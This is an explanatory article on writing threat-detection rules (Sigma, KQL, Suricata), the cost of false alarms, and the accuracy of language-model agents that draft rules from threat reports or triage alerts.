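# Writing Threat Detection Rules with Language Model Agents, and the Risks of Deploying Them Unreviewed

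## What a detection rule is and how people write one

A detection rule is a written condition that raises an alert, or blocks an action, when recorded activity on a computer system matches it. Companies, hospitals and governments run such rules, often thousands at a time, to find intruders in their networks. Detection engineering is the work of writing, testing, releasing and maintaining these rules. People have mostly done this work by hand, but security teams and software vendors now also use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to draft rules from published accounts of attacks.

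### Logs, alerts and threat reports

Computers keep records of what happens on them, including which program started, who launched it and with what command, which files it wrote, and which addresses it contacted. Cloud services and login systems keep similar records. Security teams call these records telemetry. A large organisation produces too much telemetry for people to read, so it sends the records to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which stores them in searchable tables and runs detection rules over them. Some rules check each record as it arrives, while others search the stored records on a schedule. For example, *Linux Auditd At Application Execution*, a rule from the SIEM vendor Splunk, runs once an hour.

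When a rule matches, the alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates alerts. An analyst there looks at the surrounding activity and decides whether it is an attack.

Ideas for rules often come from threat reports, which are published accounts of an attack or an attacker, also called cyber threat intelligence (CTI). A report typically describes how the intruders got in and what they ran. It may also list indicators, which are traces such as a server's internet address, a domain name or the hash of a malicious file (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents). Many reports label the attackers' methods with techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK sorts behaviour into tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve) and techniques (how they achieve it), and gives each technique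 a number.

### A rule in full

Linux has a small program called `at` that runs a command once, at a later time. Administrators use it for chores. Intruders use it to keep a foothold, because a waiting job can reopen their access after somebody has closed the connection they came in on. The usual method is to pipe a command into `at`, that is, to pass it the text with the vertical bar character. Atomic Red Team's *T1053.002*, a harmless test that imitates the attack, does it like this:

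```
echo "echo Hello from Atomic Red Team" | at now + 1 minute
```

An attacker would replace the greeting with a command that connects back to their own machine. The rule below looks for this behaviour. It is written in Sigma, an open text format for rules that search logs.

```yaml
title: Shell Command Piped to At
status: experimental
description: Detects a shell that pipes a command into the at scheduler
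tags:
    - attack.persistence
    - attack.t1053.002
logsource:
    product: linux
    category: process_creation
detection:
    selection_shell:
        Image|endswith:
            - '/sh'
            - '/bash'
            - '/dash'
    selection_pipe:
        CommandLine|contains:
            - '| at '
            - '|at '
    condition: all of selection_*
falsepositives:
    - Administrators and scripts that schedule legitimate jobs
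level: medium
```

The `title` and `description` are for human readers. The `status` line records how mature the rule is. Kaspersky lists five possible values, and "experimental" suits a new rule.

The `tags` link the rule to ATT&CK. Persistence is the tactic, and T1053.002 is the technique number for abuse of `at`. Teams use tags to see which techniques they can detect. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, counted 329 techniques across Sigma's public rule collection and found that 84 of them had only one rule each. Nobody checks that the tags fit what a rule matches, and the same study found a rule about failed access to Windows services tagged with an unrelated technique.

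The `logsource` block limits the rule to one stream of telemetry, here the record that a Linux machine makes each time a program starts. Under `detection`, `Image` is the program's path and `CommandLine` is the full command that launched it. The modifiers after the vertical bar, `endswith` and `contains`, set how values are compared, and any one value in a list is enough for a match. The `condition` line requires both named blocks to match, so the rule raises an alert when one of three common shells, programs that interpret typed commands, starts with a command line that contains a pipe into `at`. The last lines list possible harmless causes for the analyst and set the alert's urgency.

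A SIEM does not run Sigma directly. A converter translates the rule into the SIEM's own query language, which for Microsoft's products is KQL (Kusto Query Language):

```
DeviceProcessEvents
| where FileName in~ ("sh", "bash", "dash")
| where ProcessCommandLine contains "| at "
     or ProcessCommandLine contains "|at "
| project Timestamp, DeviceName, AccountName, ProcessCommandLine
```

`DeviceProcessEvents` is the table of program launches. Each `where` line keeps only the rows that satisfy it, `in~` ignores case, as Sigma does, and `project` picks the columns the analyst will see.

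The rule matches when a program launches `sh -c` followed by the whole pipeline, because the full text then appears in the shell's command line. It misses the attack when an intruder types the same pipeline into a shell that is already open, a gap that is easy to overlook. No new shell starts in that case, so the telemetry shows only `at now + 1 minute`, with no pipe in it.

Snort and Suricata, two closely related systems, inspect traffic as it crosses a network. A Suricata rule opens with an action, a protocol and a direction, followed by options that specify which part of the traffic to search and for what (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026, *How It's Made*). It can also carry information from one packet or connection to the next, whereas an ordinary Sigma rule checks one log record at a time. YARA rules search files and computer memory for strings and byte patterns, and need no logs.

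### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose the `at` rule runs over 100,000 shell launches, twelve of which belong to attacks that use `at`. The counts are invented.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8 true positives | 4 false negatives |
| Harmless activity | 12 false positives | 99,976 true negatives |

A true positive is an alert on a real attack. A false positive is an alert on harmless activity, and a false negative is an attack that raises no alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 8 of 20, or 0.40. Recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alert, here 8 of 12, or 0.67. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.50. Neither precision nor recall uses the large number at the bottom right, which counts harmless activity that raised no alert, although with attacks this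 rare it strongly affects how many false alarms the SOC has to read.

Small choices in a rule change these figures a lot. Teuwen and colleagues compare two Suricata rules for detecting an attacker who fetches a web server's configuration page, `phpinfo`. One matches the page's name in the visitor's request, so it raises alerts on requests that the server refused and misses the page when it has another name. Its F1 score on their tests was 0.56. The other matches the page's title in the server's reply, so it raises an alert only when the information has leaked, and it scored 1.0.

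### Indicators and behaviour

If a threat report describes an attack in which an `at` job connects to a particular server, a rule that matches the server's address will be precise, because hardly anybody has a harmless reason to contact it. But the attacker can rent another server in minutes, and has a reason to do so once the report is public. The rule then matches nothing or, if a new customer takes over the old address, matches connections unrelated to the attack. Rules that match file hashes go out of date in the same way, because changing one byte of a file changes its hash.

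A rule that detects behaviour still works when the attacker changes servers, because an attacker who wants a scheduled job still has to schedule it. But the rule can also match legitimate activity, because administrators schedule jobs too. Sigma's public collection of more than 3,000 rules separates generic rules, for behaviour that any attacker might show, from "emerging threat" rules, which target a specific campaign or piece of malware and matter for a limited period.

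Behaviour rules also vary in breadth. Günal (2020), in *Scheduled Task/Job At*, matches every launch of `at` or its background service, with or without a pipe. This catches commands typed into an open shell, but it also produces an alert each time an administrator uses the tool, so the rule's level is "low". Elastic's *At Job Created or Modified* looks for new files in the directory where `at` keeps its jobs, rather than for the command itself, with exceptions for software installers that write there legitimately. An intruder who avoids piping would evade the rule printed above but still leave a file.

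### From report to live rule

The work starts with choosing a report that matters to the organisation. Elastic's *Linux Detection Engineering*, a guide to the ways intruders keep access to Linux systems, covers the `at` program but notes that most distributions do not install it by default. A team would therefore first check whether its machines have it.

The rule writer next works out what the attack would leave in the logs. Elastic's researchers carried out the attack with their own tool and, in the resulting events, saw the launch of `at`, a job file and a second working file on disk, and later a shell that opened an outgoing connection. A rule can use those traces only if they are collected. Splunk's `at` rule, which is off by default, needs three kinds of record from the Linux audit service to supply the command lines. Andrea Fortuna's *Applying software engineering discipline to threat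 detection* warns that if a Sigma rule uses a field name that the target SIEM lacks, the rule converts without an error message, but the resulting query never matches anything.

Teuwen and colleagues studied how people draft rules in workshops where 60 participants, mostly master's students in security, wrote Suricata rules for a warm-up exercise and three attack scenarios. Participants could see one recording of the attack and one of harmless traffic, and could submit as many drafts as they liked. The researchers also scored every draft against recordings that the participants never saw. On average, participants spent about a third of their time on a scenario planning before they had a working rule. After that they made small edits and rarely changed to a different design, so the trace of the attack they picked at the start largely determined how good the rule could be.

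Averaged over the scenarios, precision was 0.84 and recall 0.59. The rules mostly left harmless traffic alone but missed many variants of the attack. Three working analysts from a commercial SOC had only slightly better recall, at 0.65, and previous experience made no significant difference among the 60 participants. Three analysts is a very small group, and a handful of harmless recordings is a much easier test of precision than a live network. The finding on recall is harder to dismiss. Once a rule had passed the tests participants could see, they had no more examples to learn from. Only about half tried to improve a rule after that point, and most of those who tried did not succeed.

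Back-testing supplies some of the missing examples, at least of harmless activity. The engineer runs the draft over past telemetry and checks what it would have matched. For the `at` rule, the engineer might find a nightly backup script in a month of records that pipes its jobs into the scheduler. The engineer then tunes the rule, most often by adding an exclusion, a clause that makes the SIEM ignore that script.

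Each exclusion is a sensible fix for today's noise, but people rarely remove one. Dhananjeyan and U traced nine years of changes to Sigma's public rules and counted 1,642 additions of exclusions and 304 removals. (Their software identified these automatically, and about five in six of the additions it flagged were genuine when people checked by hand.) They attribute the gap to the fact that someone is responsible for adding an exclusion when the noise appears, but nobody is responsible for removing it later, which requires knowing why it was added. A program without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on a file path by choosing the right filename. If the `at` rule ignores anything called `backup.sh`, an intruder can evade it by using that name.

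A second person then reviews the rule, and the team releases it. Fortuna recommends running the rule silently for at least seven days before release, with the SIEM recording matches but alerting nobody, and then deciding whether to tune it, switch it on or drop it. Some organisations later let a trusted rule block the activity it matches as well as report it.

People often keep revising a rule after releasing it. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, followed 6,859 rules from Sigma and from Splunk's public collection and found that authors had changed the detection logic of 56% of them. In Sigma, the first such change came a median of 60 days after the rule appeared. About 30% of rules at least three years old had an edit more than two years after their creation. Authors alternately widened and narrowed between a quarter and a third of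 rules, to catch more or to cut false alarms. These collections are public, and rules inside a company may change more often or be forgotten entirely.

Detection-as-code is an attempt to organize this upkeep by treating rules as software. The team keeps every rule in a version control system such as Git, which records the author and date of each change. A colleague reviews each proposed change, and automatic tests run before anything reaches the SIEM. Fortuna recommends at least two test events per rule, a malicious one that the rule must match and a harmless one that it must not. Many teams without this process know problems like a rule raising 4,000 alerts in a night because somebody edited it in the SIEM's console six weeks earlier and left no note. Fortuna also reports that teams who adopt the method cut their alerts by 40 to 60% within six months, but gives no data for the figure.

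### Agents

An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls a tool, reads the result, and chooses the next call until it has finished. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a query engine or a search over existing rules, that let the model work with real data instead of answering from its training alone. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft test of agents on detection engineering, gave models tools to fetch threat reports, inspect tables of telemetry and run KQL queries. One of the tasks was the `at` rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found a relevant Elastic report, tried out queries on the stored telemetry and submitted a Sigma rule and a KQL query after eleven steps. The two did not match the same events, because the Sigma rule looked for the pipe in the command line of `at`, where it does not normally appear, while the KQL query matched every launch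 of `at`, with or without a pipe.

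## What false alarms cost and how precise a rule must be

Whether a query that matches every launch of `at` is a good rule depends on how often people run `at` for harmless reasons. If nobody on the network normally uses the program, every match deserves attention, but if a hundred servers use it for backups, a malicious match will be buried among thousands of harmless ones. So before accepting a rule, a team needs to estimate how many false alerts the rule will produce and roughly how many the team can handle.

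### Rare attacks and the base rate

Suppose a network records 50 million events a day, 5 of them malicious, and a rule wrongly matches one in a million harmless events. The rule is right about 99.9999% of harmless events but still produces about 50 false alerts a day. Even if it catches all 5 malicious events, analysts receive about 55 alerts, of which 5 are real, a precision of about 9%.

The general formula is

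```
precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)
```

where `b` is the base rate, the share of events that are malicious (here one in ten million), `r` is recall, and `f` is the share of harmless events that the rule matches. Because `b` is tiny, precision is only respectable if `f` is about as tiny. For half the alerts to be real, this rule could match one harmless event in ten million, and for 90% about one in 90 million. Recall matters much less. If the rule caught 70% of the attacks instead of all of them, its precision would fall from 9% to about 6.5%.

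People who judge a detector by its accuracy alone tend to forget the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this to computer security. It describes a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. If a detector flagged all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be. Axelsson expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would write more logs without attracting proportionally more intruders. Malicious events are 200 times rarer in the 50-million-event network than in Axelsson's example.

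A rule's `f` can change over time, though the formula treats it as fixed. The `at` rule might match nothing for months and then start matching every night because an administrator installed a backup script.

### From alerts to working hours

Suppose a company has 1,000 rules and each raises half a false alert a day. On the same network, each rule would flag one harmless event in 100 million, a hundredth of the rate for the rule above, and nobody would complain about any one of them. Together they produce 500 false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 83 hours, which would fully occupy more than ten analysts on eight-hour shifts every day, including weekends. In the SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the most common size for a fully staffed SOC is 2 to 10 people.

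If an agent adds 20 rules a day, each raising false alerts at the same rate, then after a month there are 600 more rules. They raise 300 more false alerts a day and take 50 more hours a day, for a daily total of about 133 hours. The new rules may catch attacks that the old ones missed, but there are only five attacks a day to catch, while false alerts grow with every rule.

These figures are also illustrative, and the ten minutes per alert is the least certain. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, also assumes ten minutes and concludes that 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts. No SOC of ordinary size has that many, so many alerts must get far less than ten minutes, or no review at all.

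### What studies of real alerts found

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where a nine-person SOC guards the network. One network monitoring tool produced the alerts from 2018 to 2022. The researchers also had the SOC's investigation reports, so they knew which attacks had succeeded.

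From December 2020 to July 2022 the tool raised about 25,000 alerts a day. Of the 14.4 million alerts, 1,114, or about one in 13,000, came from successful attacks. Failed attacks, nearly all of them scans for open machines, caused 27%. The largest group, 49%, were benign triggers, where the rule matched what its author meant it to match but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The researchers could not classify the remaining 24%.

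A router automatically blocked the sources of 45% of the alerts, which left almost 13,800 a day. If all nine people had worked eight hours a day on nothing else, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alert. These figures come from a single open research network, where connections from all over the world are normal, and a bank's would be different. The count also leaves out alerts from every other security tool the SOC ran, so its real load was higher.

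The 99% in the title of another well-known study, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), is only one lead analyst's estimate. The study surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. One survey respondent estimated that 1 in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in 200. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives. The more useful result is that interviewees thought most false positives were benign triggers.

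The distinction matters because better rule-writing prevents only some unwanted alerts. One interviewee had a customer who sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. Attackers use a database command with the same name to destroy data, so every sale raised an alert. A more careful rule author could have avoided that. A benign trigger is harder to avoid, because the legitimate activity looks the same in the logs as an attack would. The analyst has to know that a server is about to retire, or that a colleague planned the scan. In the supercomputing centre's data, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented. The problem is worse for companies that run SOCs for other firms, according to Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage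 (AACT)*, because their analysts keep switching between clients and see little of how each one does business.

An agent that drafts a rule from a public threat report has a description of the attack but no information about the network, unless somebody gives it access to local telemetry. Rules written by outsiders already have a poor record. In a survey of 307 people by SANS and the security vendor Anvilogic (2026), practitioners traced 66% of false positives to vendor-supplied rules.

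Other recent surveys had similar results, though they collect impressions rather than counts. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), sponsored by the vendor Rapid7, 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier. The share who encountered them "very frequently" rose from 13% to 20%.

### What the noise does besides taking time

The usual worry is that false alarms tire analysts, who then miss real attacks. The standard example is Target, the American retailer. In 2013 its new detection tool spotted the malware that was stealing customers' card data, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the SOC may have been sceptical of the alarm, but it is unclear how much earlier false alarms contributed.

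There is less experimental evidence of harm from false alarms than the concern about them suggests. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) analysed results from 51 volunteers at an American university, most likely novices, who each judged 50 simulated alerts about suspicious logins. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and the median precision of the alerts it escalated was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the other group. Both groups caught real attacks at about the same rate.

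Most of the fall in precision also comes from the base rate. Someone who catches 83% of attacks and wrongly escalates a fifth of harmless alerts has a precision of about 0.80 on the first mix and 0.40 on the second, without judging any alert differently. The experiment does show that people took longer on the second mix. It lasted under an hour, so it cannot show the effects of months of false alarms, but an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock found that people missed more attacks when 99% of the alarms were false.

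Noise also hides attacks from attentive analysts. An intruder broke into a database server at the supercomputing centre in November 2021. About a month earlier, the same attacker had scanned the network on five days and set off five alerts, which did not stand out among some 25,000 a day.

False alarms can also make a team lose the rule itself. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that nobody has time to review a signature that fires constantly. The team may switch it off, or leave it on and ignore it, which is arguably worse because the technique still looks covered. Many techniques have only one Sigma rule, so losing it can leave a technique with no working detection.

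When a blocking rule raises a false alarm, it disrupts legitimate work. In blocking mode, the `at` rule would stop the nightly backup, and perhaps nobody would notice until they needed one. Target's security staff had turned off their tool's automatic malware deletion, which Alahmadi and colleagues found unsurprising because most SOCs avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business. In Lemon's survey, the share of organisations with fully automated response fell from 16% to 13%. Lemon thinks this probably reflects caution about false positives and their effect on business.

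### How precise is precise enough

Axelsson took 50% of alarms being false as the most a human operator could be expected to tolerate. He called even that very conservative, because in studies of power stations, mills and ships, most operators had lost faith in the alarm by then. But those alarms interrupt somebody, and the share of false alarms a team can accept depends on what happens after a rule matches.

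Let `B` be the value of catching an attack, `C` the cost of investigating one match, and `D` the damage from blocking something legitimate. Investigating a match pays if precision is above `C / B`. Blocking pays if precision is above `D / (B + D)`. Here is how that works out with invented costs, if catching an attack is worth $10,000:

| What a match leads to | Cost when it is false | Break-even precision |
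|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of an analyst's time | $10 | 0.1% |
| One employee locked out for half a day | $500 | 4.8% |
| The ordering system stops | $90,000 | 90% |

Hunting means looking for intruders without waiting for an alert. A hunter can accept a precision near that in the top row because they run the query when they choose, sort a thousand results in a table, discard whole groups at a glance and stop whenever they want.

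An alert-only rule has to be much more precise than the top row implies, because its alerts share a queue with those from every other rule, and each one delays the rest. An alert budget is a more practical standard than a precision figure. A team that can spend 40 hours a day on alerts can handle 240 of them at ten minutes each. Spread over 1,000 rules, that allows each rule about one false alert every four days, and over 1,600 rules about one a week. A draft that matches 15 harmless events in a 30-day back-test, which is the half-alert-a-day rule from before, is over budget. The team can tune it, keep it as a hunting query, or retire a noisier rule to make room. It can also accept the noise if the rule covers an attack that would be ruinous and that nothing else detects. A month-long back-test with no matches only puts an upper limit on how noisy a rule is likely to be.

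How precise a blocking rule must be depends mostly on what it blocks. The supercomputing centre had restricted its blocking router to patterns it trusted, but 39% of the alerts the router handled were still benign triggers, some of them scans by outside security companies. The SOC could tolerate that, presumably because temporarily blocking an outside address seldom hurts anyone. The same precision would be unacceptable in a rule that deletes files or stops programs on every computer in a company, where a single bad match can cause an outage.

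### Whether AI triage makes noisy rules affordable

All of this assumes that people read the alerts. Agents can now do the first review, known as triage, by querying the SIEM about an alert and then closing it or passing it to an analyst. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a system that triages an alert in 13 seconds for about $0.11. At that price, triaging the 800 false alerts a day would cost $87 instead of taking people 133 hours. A team could then accept broad, noisy rules to improve recall, on which the people in Teuwen and colleagues' workshops did badly. *CORTEX* (2025) describes another group of cooperating agents and reports large reductions in false positives.

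Tsegai and colleagues tested the idea on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity, 225 of them attack-related. Five common agent designs, all running on the same model, missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts, partly because the agents treated a search that found nothing as evidence that the alert was harmless. One design, which chooses each search after seeing the last result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records and 30.3% when they found some. Having the model review its own verdict made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

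Their own system, AIDA, splits the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and reaches a verdict, and the second challenges that verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. The third makes the final decision and must meet stricter requirements to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

Attacks made up 18% of those alerts, far more than in a real queue, so the results have to be adjusted for a realistic base rate. If AIDA's error rates held, the company with 800 false alerts and five real ones a day would pass its analysts about 14 alerts, a third of them real, which is a couple of hours' work. The supercomputing centre's 13,800 alerts would shrink to around 160, nearly all false, which would take 27 hours of analysts' time a day. That is still a lot for nine people, but they could do it.

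These error rates may not hold in other settings. In the test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that had matched no harmless activity. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have beaten AIDA, with five misses and no false alarms. So the benchmark barely tests noisy rules, which match both attackers and administrators. On a second recording, with different attacks and 337 alerts, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two harmless ones, which is somewhat reassuring. The model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. A current one would probably do better, but the benchmark would still include few alerts from noisy rules that also caught attacks.

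Human analysts also make mistakes when they triage alarms. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from their own queue. The employees classified 83% correctly but could seldom give a correct reason. The figure is rough because the sample is small, but an agent does not need to be perfect to be useful.

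Few teams are ready to rely on such a filter yet. In Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Crowley worries most about analysts trusting output they cannot check. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen et al., 2025) repeats an older objection to filtering alerts afterwards. Other researchers had described machine-learning filters as "end of pipe" solutions, because they deal with a flood of alerts that a more specific rule would not have produced.

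A team that has tested a triage agent on its own alerts, especially those from rules that match both attacks and routine work, can reasonably allow more false alarms from rules that only raise alerts. That testing doesn't justify allowing more from blocking rules, which act before a person or agent has reviewed the match. A blocking rule could wait 13 seconds for the agent's verdict, but an attacker's script may have finished by then.

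## How an agent turns a threat report into a draft rule

Many false alarms and missed attacks come from choices made in drafting a rule: which trace of the attack to look for, in which log, and with what exceptions. An agent drafting a rule from a threat report makes the same choices, usually in a series of steps, and can make a different kind of mistake at each one. Systems that researchers and security companies have built for this differ mainly in what the agent starts from and what it can check its draft against.

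### Reading the report

Most of these systems write Sigma rules, and *From Texts to Rules* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason. Of the 1,239 public YARA rules it examined, only two had a corresponding report with all the details the rule needed. Snort rules mostly match network addresses, which attackers can easily replace. But more than 94% of the reports the paper collected contained complete shell commands, which appear in process logs, where Sigma rules can search for them.

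*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical passage from a report by the security firm Mandiant on the hacking group APT41. In January 2020 the group used a particular internet address to attack Citrix remote-access devices through a publicly known flaw, CVE-2019-19781. It ran the command `file /bin/pwd`, which "may have" confirmed that a device was vulnerable and revealed its processor type. The agent has to extract the address, which is an indicator, and the command, which is a behaviour. It should also record that Mandiant was guessing about the command's purpose, because later steps work from the agent's summary, where a guess can easily be restated as fact.

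Indicators are the easier part. Security teams usually turn them into regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. *From IOCs to Regex* (Tseng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as slow, error-prone work that analysts still do largely by hand. Copying an indicator exactly as printed can still fail. Mandiant's report puts square brackets inside the address, a common precaution against accidental clicks, and a rule that keeps the brackets will never match the real address.

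Commands are harder to copy exactly. Cai and colleagues found that large general-purpose models often split or distorted commands, so for their own system, SIGMERGE, they trained a small model only to extract them. *LLMCloudHunter* (2024), a system for reports on attacks against cloud services, instead looks for API calls, which are requests that tell a cloud service to do something, such as create an account. It processes images as well as text, which helps when a report shows the evidence only in a screenshot.

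### Mapping behaviour to ATT&CK

The agent then identifies the ATT&CK techniques the report describes, which supply the rule's tags and help the agent interpret commands. Cai and colleagues give the example of `certutil -decode`, a Windows command that administrators use to decode files in their ordinary work and attackers use to unpack disguised malware. The techniques in the surrounding sentences, such as phishing, show which use the report is about.

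Models sometimes invent ATT&CK techniques. The Norwegian security company mnemonic tried using language models on threat reports in 2023 and gave up partly for this reason, according to its *Agentic detection engineering*. Looking techniques up in the ATT&CK catalogue solves most of this problem. *ThreatPilot* (2024), also known as IntelEX, splits a report into chunks, searches a database of ATT&CK techniques for likely matches to each chunk, and uses a model to discard those that do not fit.

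A lookup does not catch a technique that exists but that the report doesn't support. AutoSigma, a system built by Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues, inferred three techniques, including T1071.001, from a sentence about APT41 using the Citrix flaw to install Cobalt Strike beacons. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for simulated attacks that real attackers also use, and its beacons are small programs that contact the attacker for instructions. T1071.001 is the number for doing this over web protocols. Beacons can also use DNS, the internet's directory of names, and the sentence does not mention which method these used. A rule based on that label would search web traffic and miss the beacons if they used DNS.

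### Filling gaps and splitting the attack

Reports leave things out, and some systems fill the gaps from public databases. When a report contains a CVE number, AutoSigma fetches a description of the flaw, its severity and the affected software versions. When a report names a group, AutoSigma fetches the group's known tools and earlier campaigns from ATT&CK. It can therefore write rules from a thin report, but some of the rules' content comes from outside the report. On five reports about APT41, the versions that used large hosted models produced rules covering between 4 and 12 techniques per report that were not on the list of techniques that an automatic tool compiled for that report. The tool may have overlooked some of these.

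Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues count the extra techniques as a gain, and they probably are for a team that wants ideas for hunting. But a group may not have used its past tools in the attack at hand. An analyst reading the finished rule cannot tell which conditions come from evidence and which from the group's history unless the system records the source of each one.

SIGMERGE adds outside knowledge in a more controlled way, by writing an intermediate description of the attack before it writes a rule. For each shell command, it looks up the relevant technique in public catalogues of software weaknesses, attack patterns and countermeasures, and in ATT&CK's own notes on detection. A model combines the entries that seem relevant into a description with a fixed layout. A checking step then compares each part with the catalogue to catch entries that do not exist or have the wrong label, such as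 the weakness "Comparison Using Wrong Factors" appearing as "Buffer Overflow". The model still has to judge whether an entry applies to the attack. The notes on detection improved the finished rules most and the catalogue of weaknesses least, which makes sense because knowing what kind of programming mistake an attacker exploited reveals little about what will appear in a log.

In one example from Cai and colleagues, an attacker ran `Uninstall-WindowsFeature` in PowerShell, a Windows command tool, to remove part of Defender, the built-in antivirus program. A rule copied from the threat report would miss `Remove-WindowsFeature`, which does the same thing. SIGMERGE's rule matches both, but it would still miss an attacker who removed Defender by editing the Windows registry, another method they mention.

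AutoSigma also splits each attack into steps and writes separate rules for them. For the Citrix attack, the steps are finding the vulnerability, exploiting it, and downloading a malicious file with FTP, a file-transfer protocol. This suits Sigma, whose ordinary rules check one log record at a time. But some steps are suspicious only because of what came before them. Downloading a file by FTP is routine on many networks, so a rule for that step alone either raises an alert at every download or relies on a detail such as the server's address, which the attacker can change.

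Splitting also produces a lot of rules. With hosted models, AutoSigma wrote an average of 22 to 25 rules per report, while ChatGPT, without these steps, wrote 6. If each rule raised an average of half a false alert a day, as in the earlier example of a company with 1,000 rules, each report would add about a dozen false alerts a day.

### Starting from existing rules

AutoSigma starts from similar existing rules, as people who write rules often do. It converts each attack step and every rule in Sigma's public collection into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It narrows the search to the right platform and type of log and passes the closest rules to the drafting model. The model adapts one of them if it fits and otherwise uses them as examples of the format. A good template gives the draft a valid structure and field names that an experienced author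 chose.

The draft also inherits that author's assumptions. The template may need telemetry that the organisation does not collect, or exclude software that the organisation does not use. Dhananjeyan and U found that an intruder can often satisfy a path-based exclusion by choosing the right filename. A copied exclusion can therefore let an intruder evade the rule.

Cai and colleagues tested how the number of examples in the prompt affects SIGMERGE's rules, which they scored from 0 to 100 for similarity to human-written ones. The average score was 41 with no examples, 37 with five, and 45 with fifteen. They suspect that a model with only a few examples copies their details instead of learning the general pattern. Their solution is to prepare a small set of adjustments to the model's internal weights for each existing rule, then apply the adjustments for the most similar commands when drafting.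 This worked much better, but it requires a model whose weights the user can change, which rules out most commercial ones.

### Drafting, running and revising

A rule has to name real tables and fields. An agent with access to the SIEM can list the tables, read the column names and look at sample rows before it writes anything. In their benchmark, CTI-REALM, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a small model written guidance that included an instruction never to guess a table name.

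A system that works only from text has to guess. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) lists the usual errors when general-purpose models write Sigma rules: the wrong log source, nonexistent field names, and conditions that match too much. A rule with a nonexistent field can convert without an error message, as Fortuna warned, so a successful conversion does not show that the fields are real.

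*RulePilot* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can test its drafts in a live copy of Splunk. The agent starts from a plain description of the desired rule rather than a whole report. Before writing, it plans up to six steps: what to detect, which logs to use, how to filter them, which fields to extract, how to group and count the results, and how to make the query run efficiently. It writes each part of the plan in a simplified notation, then translates it into Splunk's query language. Its rules can therefore do things an ordinary Sigma rule cannot, such as count login events from each address over half an hour and keep the addresses with more than ten.

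Splunk then checks the syntax without running the query. If the query passes, the agent runs it on real logs and revises it when the results do not fit the goal.

Even so, some of the drafts are wrong. Wang and colleagues print a rule meant to detect somebody creating a login profile in Amazon's cloud and logging in soon afterwards. The query puts one event name in each row, then keeps only rows where that name is both `CreateLoginProfile` and `ConsoleLogin`. No row can meet that condition, so the rule never raises an alert. Wang and colleagues present this rule as the better of two, after a review by experts. They acknowledge that language models have trouble with field names and conditions and that a person has to check the result.

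When an agent's query returns nothing, either the query is wrong or the attack is not in the data. CTI-REALM recommends checking the column names, then loosening the text match and removing time limits. That is good advice in a benchmark, where the researchers know that the logs contain the attack. But the logs from a live network usually contain no trace of the attack, so an agent that loosens its query until something matches will end up with a rule for harmless activity.

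AutoSigma has no logs to test its drafts against and relies on a model judge. The judge scores each draft on whether it would detect the attack, makes logical sense and is correctly formatted, and the drafting model revises it until every score reaches 8 out of 10. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues added a limit of five rounds after one or two drafts kept being revised indefinitely. With the judge, the share of valid rules from hosted models rose from about 86% to 100%. This is useful, but an ordinary converter can find syntax errors without a second model. *ThreatPilot* feeds such errors back to its drafting model until none remain.

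A judge without access to the logs cannot determine whether a field exists or how many harmless events a condition would match. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues also note that they did not design their judge to catch invented details. To limit those, they rely partly on a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's output less random. Running one report through the system twice at this setting gave consistent results, but that does not rule out invented details, because a model can invent the same one twice.

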